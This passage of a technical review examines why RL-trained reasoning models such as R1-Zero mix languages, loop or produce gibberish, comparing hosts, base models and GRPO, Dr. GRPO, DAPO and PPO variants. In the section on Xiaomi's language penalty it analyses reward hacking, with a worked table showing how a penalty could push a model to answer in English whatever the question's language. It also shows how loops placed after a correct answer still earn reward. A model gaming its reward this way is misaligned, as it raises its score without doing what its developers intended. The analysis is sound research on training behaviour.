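MATH500 tests school-level mathematics and is easier than much of R1-Zero's training data. DeepSeek's mathematics training questions ranged from regional contests to international Olympiads. If language mixing is more common on harder problems, results on MATH500 would understate how often it happens.

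Studies of other models support this. Li and colleagues found that QwQ-32B-Preview wrote longer responses to harder problems, and that longer responses had slightly more switches per token and a larger non-prompt share. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern with their entropy measure on logic puzzles and multiple-choice questions. For a 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs, entropy averaged 0.11 on elementary mathematics, 0.32 on high-school mathematics and 0.39 on college mathematics. Those averages cover fifteen languages, so they do not show the effect of difficulty on Chinese questions alone.

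Neither team tested the effect of difficulty on R1-Zero. Li and colleagues had Chinese and English versions of 30 AIME problems and 118 problems from the Chinese college entrance examination, but they compared models only on MATH500. Running R1-Zero on the AIME problems would be a simple next step, although 30 problems are enough to detect only a large change.

The count may also have been higher because MATH500 consists of math problems. Wang and colleagues found more language mixing in science and mathematics than in the humanities and social sciences. Difficulty did not seem to explain the difference, since accuracy was similar. R1-Zero might therefore mix languages even less on history or philosophy questions than on MATH500.

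ARC Prize, a foundation that runs a benchmark of abstract puzzles, tested R1-Zero on harder problems. In its ARC-AGI-1 test, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. R1-Zero solved 14% of the puzzles and R1 solved 15.8%. R1-Zero used about 11,000 tokens per puzzle, nearly twice as many as R1 and about five times its own average on the English MATH500 problems.

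ARC Prize reported "little to no evidence of incoherence" in R1-Zero's output, though it acknowledged that other people online had confirmed DeepSeek's complaints. It did not report how many traces its staff read or what they would have counted as incoherent. Still, the observation is evidence against the idea that R1-Zero's writing becomes incoherent whenever it reasons at length.

ARC Prize's test has less bearing on language mixing because its prompts were presumably in English, and R1-Zero never switched languages on English problems in Li and colleagues' tests. The puzzles are also grids, which a language model usually reads and writes as rows of digits, so much of an 11,000-token response may contain no words.

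From these results, ARC Prize concluded that supervised fine-tuning is unnecessary for accurate and legible reasoning in areas where a program can check the answers. The evidence for this is weak, since R1-Zero failed 86% of the puzzles and its legibility was judged from an informal reading. ARC Prize also suggested that R1-Zero's training could create a private shorthand, which it called an internal "domain specific language". It gave no example from the traces, and heavy use of such a shorthand would fit poorly with its report that the text was coherent.

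Languages other than Chinese and English are a larger gap in the evidence. Li and colleagues' rule detects only two scripts, so the score of 0.0% on English problems means that no Chinese appeared among the English words, but it doesn't rule out a Korean word or a Spanish sentence.

Other models have produced the kind of mixture that this rule would miss. Wang and colleagues gave Arabic puzzles to the 70-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, and its traces combined Arabic, English, Persian and Chinese. On logic puzzles, R1 itself had low language entropy in Japanese (0.01), English (0.02), Arabic (0.06) and Chinese (0.08) but higher entropy in Hindi (0.22) and French (0.48). Because Wang and colleagues pooled each model's traces before calculating entropy, some of it may come from whole traces in the wrong language rather than from mixing within a trace.

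Li and colleagues tested R1-Zero only in Chinese and English, two of the languages in which R1 had low entropy. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero only on questions in those two languages, so it could behave worse than R1 on questions in French or Hindi. Wang and colleagues did not test R1-Zero, but their language detector would be suitable for checking this.

### Differences between hosts

Li and colleagues and ARC Prize both tested hosted copies of R1-Zero. A hosting company can unintentionally change a model's output, for example by storing the weights at lower precision or formatting the prompt incorrectly. No published test seems to compare hosts for R1-Zero, but a published test for R1 found a large difference between hosts.

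*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), by Jose, who posts online as Jozdien, reported long stretches of gibberish from R1. Jose gave R1 100 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-level science questions, after removing the multiple-choice options. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored the reasoning for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to read. The requests went through OpenRouter to a company called Targon.

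nostalgebraist, in *r1 cot illegibility revisited*, ran the same code with a different host, Novita. The average grade fell by almost half, and the answers improved.

| Result for R1 | Targon | Novita |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility grade | 4.31 | 2.28 |
| Traces graded 7 or higher | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The remaining answers were partly correct. No trace from Novita scored above 5, and nostalgebraist found none of them meaningfully illegible. This agrees with Emmons and colleagues' near-perfect legibility score for R1, which they obtained with a different grader.

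Targon's copy was also worse at the task, which indicates that Targon was running the model incorrectly rather than that Novita was cleaning up the text. On the questions where Targon's traces were least legible, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies stored the weights in the same 8-bit format, so reduced precision alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

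nostalgebraist first let OpenRouter divide the requests between Novita and Microsoft's Azure, then kept only Novita because many of Azure's responses ended without a final answer. DeepSeek no longer offered R1 through its own service, so there was no official copy to compare with, but Novita's better accuracy makes it likely that its copy was closer to the model DeepSeek released.

Jose accepted the criticism in a comment on the post, and wrote that the paper "doesn't substantiate some of its claims and conclusions with good evidence". Jose also said that the experiment should have tested each host's accuracy, and that the grader had sometimes given high illegibility scores to text that was merely hard to follow. Jose thought the paper's results for Qwen models were less sensitive to the host, but was not confident. Grades from this experiment are therefore poor evidence about how unreadable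 R1's reasoning is, and the same caution applies to grades for any other model run on an unchecked host.

Li and colleagues also used OpenRouter, and different companies may have handled their requests for R1 and R1-Zero. A faulty host would be an odd explanation for R1-Zero's low count, since the fault on Targon made the text worse. A fault could more easily have raised R1's count, but R1 produced no Chinese at all on their 500 English problems, which would be surprising if its copy had been badly damaged. Li and colleagues ran QwQ-32B-Preview themselves and found no discrepancy between its accuracy and the developer's published figures. The same comparison for the hosted copies of R1 and R1-Zero would show whether either had a serious fault.

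## Language mixing reported by developers of other open models

Reports from developers who used other starting models help test whether R1-Zero's language mixing is peculiar to its starting model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Four teams have described language mixing in reasoning models they trained, but only one, at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, clearly saw it in a model trained directly from a base model.

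### Chinese words in English logic puzzles

*Logic-RL* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work out from characters' statements which of them are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. A program generated fewer than 5,000 of these puzzles, all in English, with three to seven characters each. Training lasted 3,600 steps of eight puzzles each and used a modified version of REINFORCE++, an algorithm that had outperformed GRPO in the team's comparison.

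The main run started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which was already instruction-tuned, so the result is not an RL-Zero model. The reward was still answer-only. A response earned 1 point for correct format and 2 for a correct answer, and lost points for errors in either.

During the first 1,800 steps, Chinese words appeared in the English responses and gradually became more common. The final answers stayed in English, presumably because the reward required it, as Xie and colleagues suggest. They plotted the frequency of Chinese words, but the plot does not show what share of responses mixed languages. Their descriptions are also inconsistent, calling the model's use of Chinese "frequent" in one place and "occasional" in another.

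In the example trace they published, the model begins a six-person knights-and-knaves puzzle in English, then switches to Chinese for the rest. The Chinese is mostly easy to follow, although the model translates "knave" as "traitor". But the logic is wrong. The model assumes that Jacob is a knight and infers that Benjamin is a knave, then treats Benjamin's statement as true. It concludes that Sophia, Evelyn and Jacob are the knights, but in the only consistent solution, everyone except Jacob is a knight.

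One bad trace does not show that switching languages caused the mistake. Xie and colleagues also compared answer scores across many responses and found that those containing certain words from other languages generally scored lower. They concluded that language mixing "significantly decreases reasoning ability" and recommended penalizing it.

That conclusion is too strong, because harder puzzles could cause both the mixing and the errors. Suppose half the puzzles are easy, and the model gets 95% of them right and mixes languages on 2%. On the hard half, it gets 60% right and mixes languages on 20%. Even if mixing made no difference to accuracy within either half, mixed responses would be right only 63% of the time, compared with 79% for the others. Xie and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for difficulty.

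Another result from the same analysis shows that these comparisons are weak evidence. Responses containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher than responses without it, while those containing "reevaluate" scored lower. The spelling is very unlikely to have affected the reasoning. Xie and colleagues found that the model almost never used the unhyphenated form, so its score probably reflects a handful of responses. The scores for some of the Chinese words could also reflect only a few responses.

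They also trained one model from Qwen2.5-7B-Base and another from its instruction-tuned counterpart, using the same method, so they could have tested whether instruction tuning reduces mixing. Accuracy and reward developed almost identically in the two models, though the base model's responses lengthened faster. They compared how far each model drifted from its starting model, but not the language of the responses.

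### Xiaomi's language penalty

Xiaomi's account in *MiMo* (2025) is the closest parallel to DeepSeek's. Xiaomi trained MiMo-7B-RL-Zero directly from its base model, MiMo-7B-Base, for at least 2,500 steps with a modified version of GRPO. The training data consisted of 100,000 mathematics problems and 30,000 programming problems. Xiaomi does not specify the language of the problems, but its discussion of mixing implies that the model had to handle both Chinese and English.

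Xiaomi reported language mixing during this training, as DeepSeek had with R1-Zero, but gave no count or example. Xiaomi used no format reward and removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from a reference model, so mixing can occur without either.

Like DeepSeek-V3-Base, MiMo-7B-Base can handle both Chinese and English. It scored 68.7% on C-Eval, a set of exam questions in Chinese. Xiaomi's experience therefore doesn't show whether a base model with little Chinese in its pretraining would behave the same way.

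Xiaomi tried to solve the problem by penalizing responses that mixed languages. A program can easily find Chinese characters in an English response, but detecting English mixed into a Chinese response is much harder, because equations and code contain English words even when the surrounding text is Chinese. The penalty did not eliminate mixing, and it created a risk of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing what the designers intended. Xiaomi's example was a model that responds in English whatever the language of the question.

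Some invented numbers show how that could happen. Suppose a program deducts 0.2 points from any response that contains both Chinese characters and Latin words. A Chinese geometry solution that mentions "sin" loses 0.2, while a solution written entirely in English loses nothing. Now suppose the model answers a Chinese question eight times, four times in each language, and gets half the answers right in each. GRPO's formula gives these advantages:

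| Response to a Chinese question | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| English, right | 1.0 | +1.18 |
| Chinese, right | 0.8 | +0.78 |
| English, wrong | 0.0 | −0.78 |
| Chinese, wrong | −0.2 | −1.18 |

The model is equally accurate in both languages, but training pushes it towards English. Excluding common mathematical strings, as Li and colleagues did in their counts, would reduce this problem, though less for programming questions, where variable names and comments can be ordinary English words.

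Xiaomi's main description of the training lists accuracy as the only reward, so Xiaomi presumably abandoned the penalty. For another model, MiMo-7B-RL, it fine-tuned the base model on about 500,000 worked examples before reinforcement learning, excluding examples with mixed languages. Comparing the two models' traces would show whether this fine-tuning reduces mixing, but Xiaomi discusses mixing only for the model trained directly from the base model.

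### Chinese and Russian in Mistral's early runs

The French company Mistral had the same problem with its own models. *Magistral* (2025) reports that preliminary runs without language constraints "frequently" produced a mixture of English, Chinese and Russian words. Mistral described these outputs as coherent but undesirable for users. It gave no count, and its description of these runs omits their starting model and length.

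The finished model, Magistral Medium, started from Mistral Medium 3. Mistral wrote that reinforcement learning maintained or improved that model's ability to follow instructions and call functions, so Mistral Medium 3 had probably already had some tuning. The early runs may have started from a similar model. Mistral trained Magistral Medium on mathematics and programming problems, using a version of GRPO that, like Xiaomi's, had no penalty for drifting from a reference model.

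Mistral did not train Magistral Medium on reasoning traces from other companies' models, so the mixing is less likely to have come from imitating R1 or another model that mixes Chinese and English. Text from such models could still have entered the pretraining data through the web.

To keep the reasoning in the user's language, Mistral made three changes:

- It translated 10% of its English problems into French, Spanish, Italian, German, Chinese and Russian.
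- It added an instruction to the prompt to write both the reasoning and the answer in the language of the question.
- It gave an extra 0.1 points when a language classifier found that the question, the reasoning and the answer were all in the same language. A correct answer in the right format otherwise earned 1 point.

Mistral removed formulas and code before running the classifier, which avoids much of the difficulty that Xiaomi described. A model could not earn the bonus by always responding in English, because its response had to be in the same language as the question.

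Mistral reported that the model then followed the user's language with "minimal code-switching", another term for language mixing, and maintained its performance on reasoning tasks. Mistral made the changes together, so this result does not show how much each one contributed. The bonus alone may have done little about isolated foreign words, because the classifier labels each part of the exchange as a whole and would probably still label a long English trace with a few Russian words as English.

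### QwQ-32B-Preview's stated limitation

Qwen's *QwQ-32B-Preview* model card lists language mixing as the first limitation, stating that the model "may mix languages" or switch between them unexpectedly. Another version in the card's edit history has "may occasionally mix different languages". Neither version includes a count, but "occasionally" is an understatement for Chinese math problems, where Li and colleagues found switches on 77.4% of them.

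The QwQ-32B-Preview model card lists Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, as the starting point. QwQ-32B-Preview is therefore a second case of language mixing in a reasoning model built on a tuned Qwen2.5 model. It is weaker evidence than the puzzle experiment for the effect of answer-only rewards, because the card does not explain how Qwen trained the model to reason.

### Analyses that measured something else

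A developer who checks a model's traces for language mixing and finds none has produced useful evidence, but even a thorough analysis of other features of the text does not show whether the model mixed languages.

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained RL-Zero models from Qwen2.5 base models, including one with 32 billion parameters. They used PPO, a reward based only on the answer, and about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning questions, many from English-language sources such as AIME. In their quality analysis, they searched the responses for five English expressions associated with reflection, including "wait," and "alternatively,". They also read outputs from before and after step 680, when rewards and response lengths began to rise faster, and noticed more reflection in the later ones.

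That search would have missed any Chinese text, including the Chinese equivalent of "wait". Hu and colleagues released the model's weights, so other researchers can count the languages in its output. The result would be interesting because DeepSeek trained its smaller RL-Zero model from the same base model.

Hu and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model trained for 1,200 steps, a third as many as the puzzle model. But each step used 128 questions instead of eight, so the model attempted more than five times as many questions, counting repeats. Step counts from different papers are therefore a poor way to compare how much opportunity models had to change their language.

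In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues reported a much larger experiment in *Ring-Zero*. They applied reinforcement learning to two base models from the Chinese company Ant Group, one with 104 billion parameters and one with a trillion. They rewarded the models for giving correct answers and using the required tags. The larger model's first stage of training lasted at least 3,600 steps.

Tang and colleagues name "poor readability" as a common fault of simple RL-Zero training. They use the term for reasoning that lacks clear structure and formatting. To assess it, they had a language model compare their trillion-parameter model's traces with those of four other models on 90 AIME problems. The judge compared the traces on logical coherence, clarity of expression and errors in reasoning, and usually rated their model's traces better. The criteria do not include language, so a trace in two languages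 could do well if its argument was sound.

The finished model was also trained on more than final answers. After the first stage, Tang and colleagues selected the model's shortest correct traces, removed redundant passages and fine-tuned the base model on the results before continuing with reinforcement learning. This would have given them a chance to remove mixed-language traces, although they mention only correctness and length as selection criteria.

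Their experiment suggests that RL-Zero models can develop a readable layout without being rewarded for it, so the layout faults DeepSeek found in R1-Zero may not be inevitable. The trillion-parameter model began dividing its reasoning into numbered steps with headings, whereas the 104-billion-parameter model needed a specially designed reward to do so. However, the experiment compared only two models, and the published traces are selected examples.

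*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a paper on reasoning in Greek, cites an experiment in which training a small model with a reward for accuracy alone reduced its language consistency to zero. Adding a language reward reportedly restored consistency without reducing accuracy. A consistency of zero suggests that the model had abandoned the intended language altogether rather than mixing it with others.

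Some developers also guard against language mixing in training that doesn't check final answers. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), from the chip company Nvidia, describes a stage that uses a reward model instead. For responses with reasoning, the reward model scores only the final summary, so the wording of the trace doesn't affect that score, much as in answer-only training. Nvidia therefore added a separate penalty that applies only to English questions, the case that Xiaomi found easy. If a response contained non-English text anywhere, including in the trace, its score became the lowest in the batch minus 10. The penalty shows that Nvidia considered mixing a risk, but not how often its models mixed languages.

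### Pretraining languages and instruction tuning

Mistral's report is the best evidence that mixing is not limited to models from Chinese companies. It is also the only one of the four reports that mentions Russian, which would be hard to explain if mixing depended on pretraining mostly in Chinese and English. Pretraining may still determine which languages a model mixes, since a model can only write languages it has learned, and Mistral's models are multilingual.

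The four reports cover only three model families besides DeepSeek's: Qwen2.5, MiMo and Mistral. The puzzle model and QwQ-32B-Preview were both built from Qwen2.5 models, so much of their pretraining was probably the same. Qwen2.5 and MiMo come from Chinese companies, and the evidence for Mistral is a brief remark about preliminary runs.

The model that used some Chinese on Arabic puzzles in Wang and colleagues' tests was built on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but it could have learned to do this from the R1 outputs in its training data. A Llama model that learned to reason only through training on final answers would be a more useful comparison.

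*Olmo 3* (2025) offers an even better opportunity to check whether the languages in reasoning traces match those in the pretraining data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit research organisation, trained a family of RL-Zero models from its Olmo 3 base model on mathematics, code and other tasks. It removed training questions that overlapped with the base model's earlier training data, so that memorised answers would not distort the results. The institute also publishes its pretraining data, so researchers can measure how much Chinese or Russian it contains. The models from *SimpleRL-Zoo* could provide a broader comparison, though with less information about pretraining.

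The puzzle experiment shows that a model can mix in Chinese even if its reinforcement learning includes no Chinese questions, since all the training puzzles were in English. Mistral's problems were also in English before it translated some of them to fix the mixing. This makes it more surprising that R1-Zero never switched to Chinese on Li and colleagues' 500 English problems, possibly because Li and colleagues used greedy decoding, while Xie and colleagues sampled responses during training at a temperature of 0.7.

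Starting from an instruction-tuned model does not prevent mixing. The puzzle model was instruction-tuned before this training and still began to use Chinese, and Qwen lists a tuned model as the starting point for QwQ-32B-Preview. Tuning may still make mixing less common, but testing this would require training a base model and its tuned version in the same way and counting the languages each one uses. Xie and colleagues and Xiaomi each trained a suitable pair of models but did not publish these counts.

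### How selective reporting affects the evidence

These reports cannot show what proportion of models trained on final answers mix languages, because developers choose whether to look for mixing and whether to report it. A company like Mistral, whose customers write in many languages, has a commercial reason to care about mixing. Researchers trying to raise a model's score on English mathematics problems may not notice a few Chinese words, or may not think them worth reporting.

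Someone reading responses informally is also much more likely to notice frequent mixing than rare mixing. If 10% of a model's responses contain a switch, someone who reads 50 of them at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one. If only 1% contain a switch, the chance is about 39%. Published remarks therefore probably overrepresent models that mix languages often and omit many that do it occasionally.

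Mistral fixed language mixing before it released Magistral, so someone who tested only the released model might wrongly conclude that Mistral's training had never caused it. They would need early checkpoints to find out otherwise, and companies rarely publish those.

For these reasons, the reports are better evidence that mixing can occur with a given starting model than that it is more common with some starting models than others. The table below lists the reports by starting model and includes the two analyses of RL-Zero models that examined other features of the text.

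| Starting model | Type | Developer | Language of questions | Algorithm | Steps | What the developer reported | Languages counted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | Tuned | Microsoft Research Asia and partners | English | Modified REINFORCE++ | 3,600 | Chinese words in English reasoning | Frequency of Chinese words only |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Tuned | Qwen | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | QwQ-32B-Preview may mix languages | No |
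| MiMo-7B-Base | Base | Xiaomi | Probably Chinese and English | Modified GRPO | At least 2,500 | Language mixing during training | No |
| Not stated for the early runs; Mistral Medium 3 for the finished model | Probably tuned | Mistral | English at first | Modified GRPO | Not stated | Frequent mixing of English, Chinese and Russian | No |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Base | StepFun and Tsinghua University | Probably mostly English | PPO | 1,200 | More reflection in later responses | Not in the quality analysis |
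| Ling-2.5, 104 billion and 1 trillion parameters | Base | Ant Group and partners | Not stated | Policy gradient with GRPO-style advantages | At least 3,600 in the first stage (larger model) | Clear structure in the larger model's reasoning | Not in the comprehensibility test |

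## Repetition and nonsense text across base models and training algorithms

Repetition is easier to study than language mixing because it affects response length, which researchers already track. Several teams have compared training runs that differ in the starting model or the training algorithm, and some read the long responses and found loops or gibberish. Few counted such text, so most of their numbers measure length.

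### Llama and Qwen under the same training

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, made the simplest comparison of base models. They applied the same GRPO training to two models with about 3 billion parameters, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. Each model answered about 8,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, at a temperature of 1.0 and with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The training did not penalize the models for moving away from the base model.

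Qwen's correct responses grew steadily longer and stayed coherent. The average length of Llama's responses rose sharply until it reached the limit. These responses typically began with the box that marks a final answer and then repeated themselves until the software cut them off. Llama's test scores barely improved, and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, its score fell.

Most loops get no reward, but Llama's could, because it gave its answer before looping. If the checker accepts an answer at the start of a response, the loop after it doesn't reduce the reward, and when the answer is right, GRPO raises the probability of the repeated tokens too. The lengths that Wang, Zhou and colleagues plotted are for correct responses, so a response could evidently loop to the length limit and still count as correct. Answer-only training can therefore reinforce loops as well as discourage them.

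Llama and Qwen differ in many ways, so this comparison alone does not explain the loops. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore changed one thing at a time. They continued Llama's pretraining on 20 billion tokens of mathematical web text, which they call mid-training, and then repeated the reinforcement learning. After mid-training on FineMath-4plus, Llama's responses still ran to the length limit, now repeating "Solution" statements after an opening box. After the same amount of mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, Llama's scores rose substantially, and the researchers reported no such loops.

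This is good evidence that a model's earlier training data affects whether it loops. But FineMath does not always lead to failure. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) also applied reinforcement learning to a version of Llama-3.2-3B already trained on FineMath, and it learned much better than the original Llama. They used a different prompt and a modified version of GRPO, so the effect of FineMath probably depends on the training method.

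When Wang, Zhou and colleagues used long worked solutions for a tenth of the mid-training data, Llama's scores improved, but its reinforcement learning became unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp rises in response length. Using instruction-following examples for 1% of the data improved scores after 150 steps but did not prevent the later decline.

### Ten base models

*SimpleRL-Zoo* trained ten base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5 families. At each step, a model answered 1,024 questions eight times each, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. Responses grew longer in nine of the ten models. DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses, for example, went from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 steps, while its accuracy more than tripled.

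For most models, fewer than 5% of test responses reached the length limit, so endless loops did not cause most of the growth in length. The clearest exception was Mistral-7B-v0.1. Many of its responses hit the limit, and the researchers found "incoherent, mixed-language gibberish" in them. Xiaomi's model, also an RL-Zero model, mixed languages too, but Xiaomi did not describe its text as nonsense.

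Mistral-7B-v0.1 nevertheless improved from 21.2% to 75.0% on GSM8K and from 4.2% to 15.8% on MATH500. Gains of that size would be surprising if all its responses were gibberish. Perhaps only some of them were, or the scores came from a checkpoint before the problem was at its worst. The team did not count the nonsensical responses, so it is hard to tell which.

The ten runs do not isolate the effect of the base model, because the team gave weaker models easier questions and simpler prompts. Mistral-7B-v0.1 failed despite the easiest questions. In a separate test on harder questions, its responses became much longer but no more accurate. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, was less accurate and gave shorter responses on the easier sets.

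GRPO's formula partly explains this. Before training, Mistral-7B-v0.1 solved 4.2% of the MATH500 problems. If every attempt had that chance of success, all eight responses to a question would fail 71% of the time (0.958^8), and those groups would provide no training signal. For Qwen2.5-7B, which started at 64.6%, only about 3% of groups would be all correct or all incorrect. Mistral therefore learns mainly from rare successes, whose large advantages would make training erratic, but this doesn't explain why its responses get longer instead of shorter.

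Two other comparisons in the same work changed a single setting:

- **Responses per question.** With one or four responses per question, Mistral-Small-24B's responses grew rapidly without a matching gain in accuracy. With 32, its lengths were steadier, and after 100 steps its accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher than with eight.
- **Format penalty.** The team tried deducting a point when a response did not put its answer in a box. Llama-3.1-8B then wrote much longer responses early in training and failed to improve. Qwen2.5-7B, which could already follow the format, lost accuracy later, and its responses became shorter.

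The format penalty also shows that collapse doesn't always make responses long. Counting the responses that hit the length limit would have caught Llama's problem but probably not Qwen's.

### How dividing by length weakens the penalty

GRPO as DeepSeek described it in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens in each response before it averages over responses. If response i has advantage A_i and |o_i| tokens, each of its tokens has a weight proportional to

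A_i / |o_i|

In the earlier example of eight responses with three right answers, a wrong response had an advantage of −0.77. Each of its tokens has a weight of −0.00077 if the response is 1,000 tokens long, and one-tenth of that, −0.000077, if it is 10,000 tokens long.

Liu and colleagues point out that this favours short responses when the answer is right and long ones when it is wrong. Training still makes long wrong responses less likely, but it discourages each of their tokens less, so the model's remaining wrong responses tend to be longer.

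Dividing by length weakens the penalty for starting a loop more than the penalty for continuing one. In a 10,000-token loop, each word gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 1,000-token failure. The repeated words appear hundreds of times, so their small penalties add up, but the penalty for starting the loop applies only once.

Liu and colleagues corrected the bias in a version they named Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO done right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of each response's length. It also omits the division by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and partners, describes another correction, which divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

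Suppose seven of the eight responses have 1,000 tokens each, and the eighth, one of the five wrong ones, loops until it reaches 10,000. The three rules treat the loop as follows.

| Rule | Divisor | Penalty per token in the loop, compared with other wrong responses | Loop's share of the group's total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* | Length of the response | One-tenth | 20% |
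| *DAPO* | Tokens in the whole group (17,000) | Equal | 71% |
| Dr. GRPO | A constant | Equal | 71% |

Because the loop raises the group's total from 8,000 tokens to 17,000, DAPO's rule gives each token in the other responses, including the correct ones, less than half the weight it would otherwise have had. Dr. GRPO avoids this side effect because its divisor is fixed.

In their main experiment, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward began to improve more slowly. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong responses much shorter on five mathematics tests, without lowering accuracy. However, the researchers measured length, not repetition, so some of the text that disappeared may have been readable but unsuccessful reasoning.

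*RL in Name Only?* (2025) supports the idea that wrong responses cause the extra length. In its experiments with a simpler fine-tuning method, a model trained on both right and wrong responses wrote more than one trained only on right responses. Using the unbiased formula may not change much besides length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used it to repeat a comparison of training on right and wrong responses, and found the same accuracy trends.

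When the ByteDance team trained Qwen2.5-32B, it found that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words. Averaging the loss within each response made the model's choice of words more random and its responses too long. Weighting every token equally limited both problems. This raised the 2024 AIME score only from 41% to 42%, but it made training more stable.

Dividing by response length is not the only cause of these failures, because the *SimpleRL-Zoo* team had already removed it when Mistral-7B-v0.1 began to write gibberish. Llama's loops in *OctoThinker* may also have occurred without it. *OctoThinker* used training software called verl, whose GRPO left out the division by default, according to *SimpleRL-Zoo*. However, Liu and colleagues list verl's PPO code among programs that divide by response length.

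It is also unclear whether the length bias affected R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may be part of why R1-Zero's responses grew longer. But the training formula in DeepSeek's R1 papers doesn't divide by length, and the papers don't show whether the training code did. The ByteDance team suspected that DeepSeek had omitted important details, because the team's first GRPO run scored only 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek reached 47% with the same base model. The bias is therefore only a possible explanation for the "endless repetition" mentioned on R1-Zero's model card.

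### Whether a learned critic catches repetition

PPO uses a critic, a network that predicts reward, which lets it treat parts of a response differently. Hu and colleagues used PPO for Open-Reasoner-Zero and credited the critic with keeping training stable. In their comparison, the critic gave lower values to repetitive text than to coherent text, and repeated tokens had more negative advantages under PPO than under GRPO. They argue that GRPO has trouble distinguishing correct responses that are sound from correct responses that contain loops, which can lead to collapse. Llama's behaviour in *OctoThinker* is consistent with that argument.

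Hu and colleagues' settings make the advantage formula simple. If V_t is the critic's prediction just before token t, and R is the final reward, then

A_t = R − V_t

Suppose the critic predicts a 60% chance of success just before a loop and 5% after several repeats, and the response fails. The first repeated token has an advantage of −0.60, and the later ones have −0.05. This would help training because the largest penalty falls where the loop starts, whereas GRPO gives every token in the response the same advantage.

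By the same formula, a lower prediction makes the advantage of a failed response less negative. Low values for repeated text, which Hu and colleagues offer as the explanation, therefore cannot by themselves account for the heavier penalty they observed. One case that would fit their observation is a question on which every response fails, because GRPO then gives all tokens an advantage of zero, while PPO still penalizes any token at which the critic expected some chance of success. Hu and colleagues also rescaled advantages across each batch, which could have contributed.

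The critic also predicts reward, not writing quality, so it gives repetitive text a lower value only if repetition tends to accompany failure. If a model states the right answer and then loops, an accurate critic would keep predicting success, and training would not discourage the loop.

In project notes, Hu, Han and colleagues illustrated the critic's behaviour with a single bad response, with each token coloured by its predicted value. Hu and colleagues' NeurIPS abstract describes the evidence as quantitative. Two papers from 2026 suggest that critics usually do less well within a response. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* reports that critics distinguish one response from another but fail to follow changes in value within the same response. In *TPPO*, a standard critic correctly predicted whether the value had risen or fallen about 50.5% of the time, which is close to chance. These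 results limit Hu and colleagues' claim more than they contradict it, because an obvious loop may be much easier to detect than a subtle mistake in algebra.

A critic doesn't seem necessary for every base model. *SimpleRL-Zoo* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 8,000 problems with PPO, which uses a critic, and with GRPO, which doesn't. Both versions reached similar accuracy and response lengths, with GRPO slightly ahead. The test was not especially demanding, because the model was already good at the problems.

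The stability of Open-Reasoner-Zero also varied with lambda, a PPO setting that controls how much the advantage depends on the final reward instead of the critic's later predictions. Hu and colleagues found that response length was unstable at 0.95 and steady at 1.0, where the formula above applies. Training was also more stable on English questions alone than on a mixture of English and Chinese. They tested this because another project had blamed poor results on simpler patterns in its Chinese questions, so the language itself may not have been the cause.

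### Loops that come from greedy decoding

Decoding settings can also make a model loop. DeepSeek noted that greedy decoding increased repetition in models with long reasoning. For example, a model that has just finished a sentence might assign a 60% probability to repeating it and 40% to moving on. Greedy decoding would repeat the sentence, and would keep repeating it until the length limit if the probabilities stayed the same. With sampling at a temperature of 1.0, the chance of five repeats in a row would be only about 8% (0.6^5). At DeepSeek's test temperature of 0.6, it would be about 13%.

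Sampling helps much less if the model is very likely to repeat itself. With a 99.9% chance of repeating at each opportunity, 37% of loops would still be running after 1,000 repeats, even at a temperature of 1.0. The model learned this behaviour in pretraining or reinforcement learning, and changing the decoding method will not reliably remove it.

Llama's training responses in *OctoThinker* and Mistral-7B-v0.1's test responses in *SimpleRL-Zoo* were sampled at temperature 1.0, so greedy decoding did not cause those failures. The evidence for R1-Zero is less direct. DeepSeek applied a repetition filter to R1-Zero traces sampled at the same temperature, which suggests that the model sometimes repeated itself without greedy decoding. But DeepSeek did not report how many traces the filter removed, or which settings produced the repetition mentioned on the model card.

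The sampling temperature used in training can also affect whether a model repeats itself under greedy decoding. *SimpleRL-Zoo* compares versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B trained at temperatures from 0.6 to 1.2. Those trained at higher temperatures performed better overall, but they often became repetitive under greedy decoding and needed a higher temperature in testing too. Those trained at lower temperatures did best when tested at lower temperatures. Testing every model greedily may therefore produce loops that the model seldom produced during training.

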